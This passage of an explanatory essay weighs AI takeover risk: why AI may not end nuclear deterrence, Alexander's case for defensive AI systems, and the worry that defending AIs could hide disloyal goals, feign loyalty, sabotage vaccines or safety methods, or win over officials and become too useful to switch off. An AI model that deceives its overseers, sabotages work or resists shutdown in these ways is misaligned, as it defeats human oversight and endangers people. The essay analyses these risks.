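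Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in *Foreign Affairs* (2025) that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence soon. An attacker would need to find nearly every weapon, stop the enemy from giving orders, or shoot down almost everything launched. If an AI had a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one survived (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to ruin dozens of cities. The defender could also build decoys, move its weapons more often, or use AI to look for its own weak points.

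These doubts are well founded for a surprise attack by a state, since no leader could rehearse it and even a small failure would be catastrophic. But missiles deter only attacks that a government can recognise and trace to an enemy. They don't protect against an AI that slowly wins over officials, corrupts the computers that transmit orders, or becomes too useful to switch off. People would need to notice that kind of takeover to resist it, and would probably need AI to help them.

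### Defenders with AI of their own

Alexander's main reason for optimism is that developers would build many slightly less intelligent AI systems before a world-threatening one, and people could use these for defence. For example, if millions of AI systems warned that a certain virus could become a terrible weapon, they could develop vaccines before a more dangerous AI could use it. The defenders would have laboratories, computers, data and human help, while the attacker would have to work in secret. Alexander therefore thinks that AI good enough to protect people will probably come before AI good enough to destroy them, though he still put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about a third.

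The argument depends on AI improving gradually. If AI jumped from ordinary ability to vast superiority in one step, no nearly equal systems would exist to help with the defence. MIRI points to Go, where something close to this happened. Alexander thought progress in language models up to 2023 had been steadier, and the models kept improving in many smaller steps after that.

The most serious reply, which Alexander raises himself, is that the defending systems may not be loyal. Training might produce an AI with hidden goals its developers never intended. If it were clever enough, it would behave well and wait, as a Soviet sympathiser in the 1950s might have joined the CIA and acted like a patriot for years. Few people can keep up such a pretence, but it might be easier for an AI. Using such systems against a hostile AI would be like forming an anti-Soviet unit entirely of Soviet spies. The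 disloyal systems could produce vaccines that did not work or safety methods with hidden faults, and help to train the AI that eventually took over.

Kim Philby showed how much damage one such person can do, but most of his colleagues were loyal and eventually came to suspect him. People could likewise catch some disloyal AI systems by checking their work and comparing different models' answers. Checking an idea is often easier than inventing it, though this helps more with a proof than with a military strategy. Alexander is less confident that people would react sensibly after catching one disloyal system. They might decide that the fault was limited to that one system, such as a cake-making robot, and keep using all the others.

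Much also depends on whether the defending systems would all be disloyal at once. If each of ten unrelated human advisers had a 20% chance of being a traitor, the chance that all ten were traitors would be about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). Ten copies of the same AI would probably share any hidden goal, so the chance that all ten were disloyal would be close to 20%. Models from different companies would fall in between, because the companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods.
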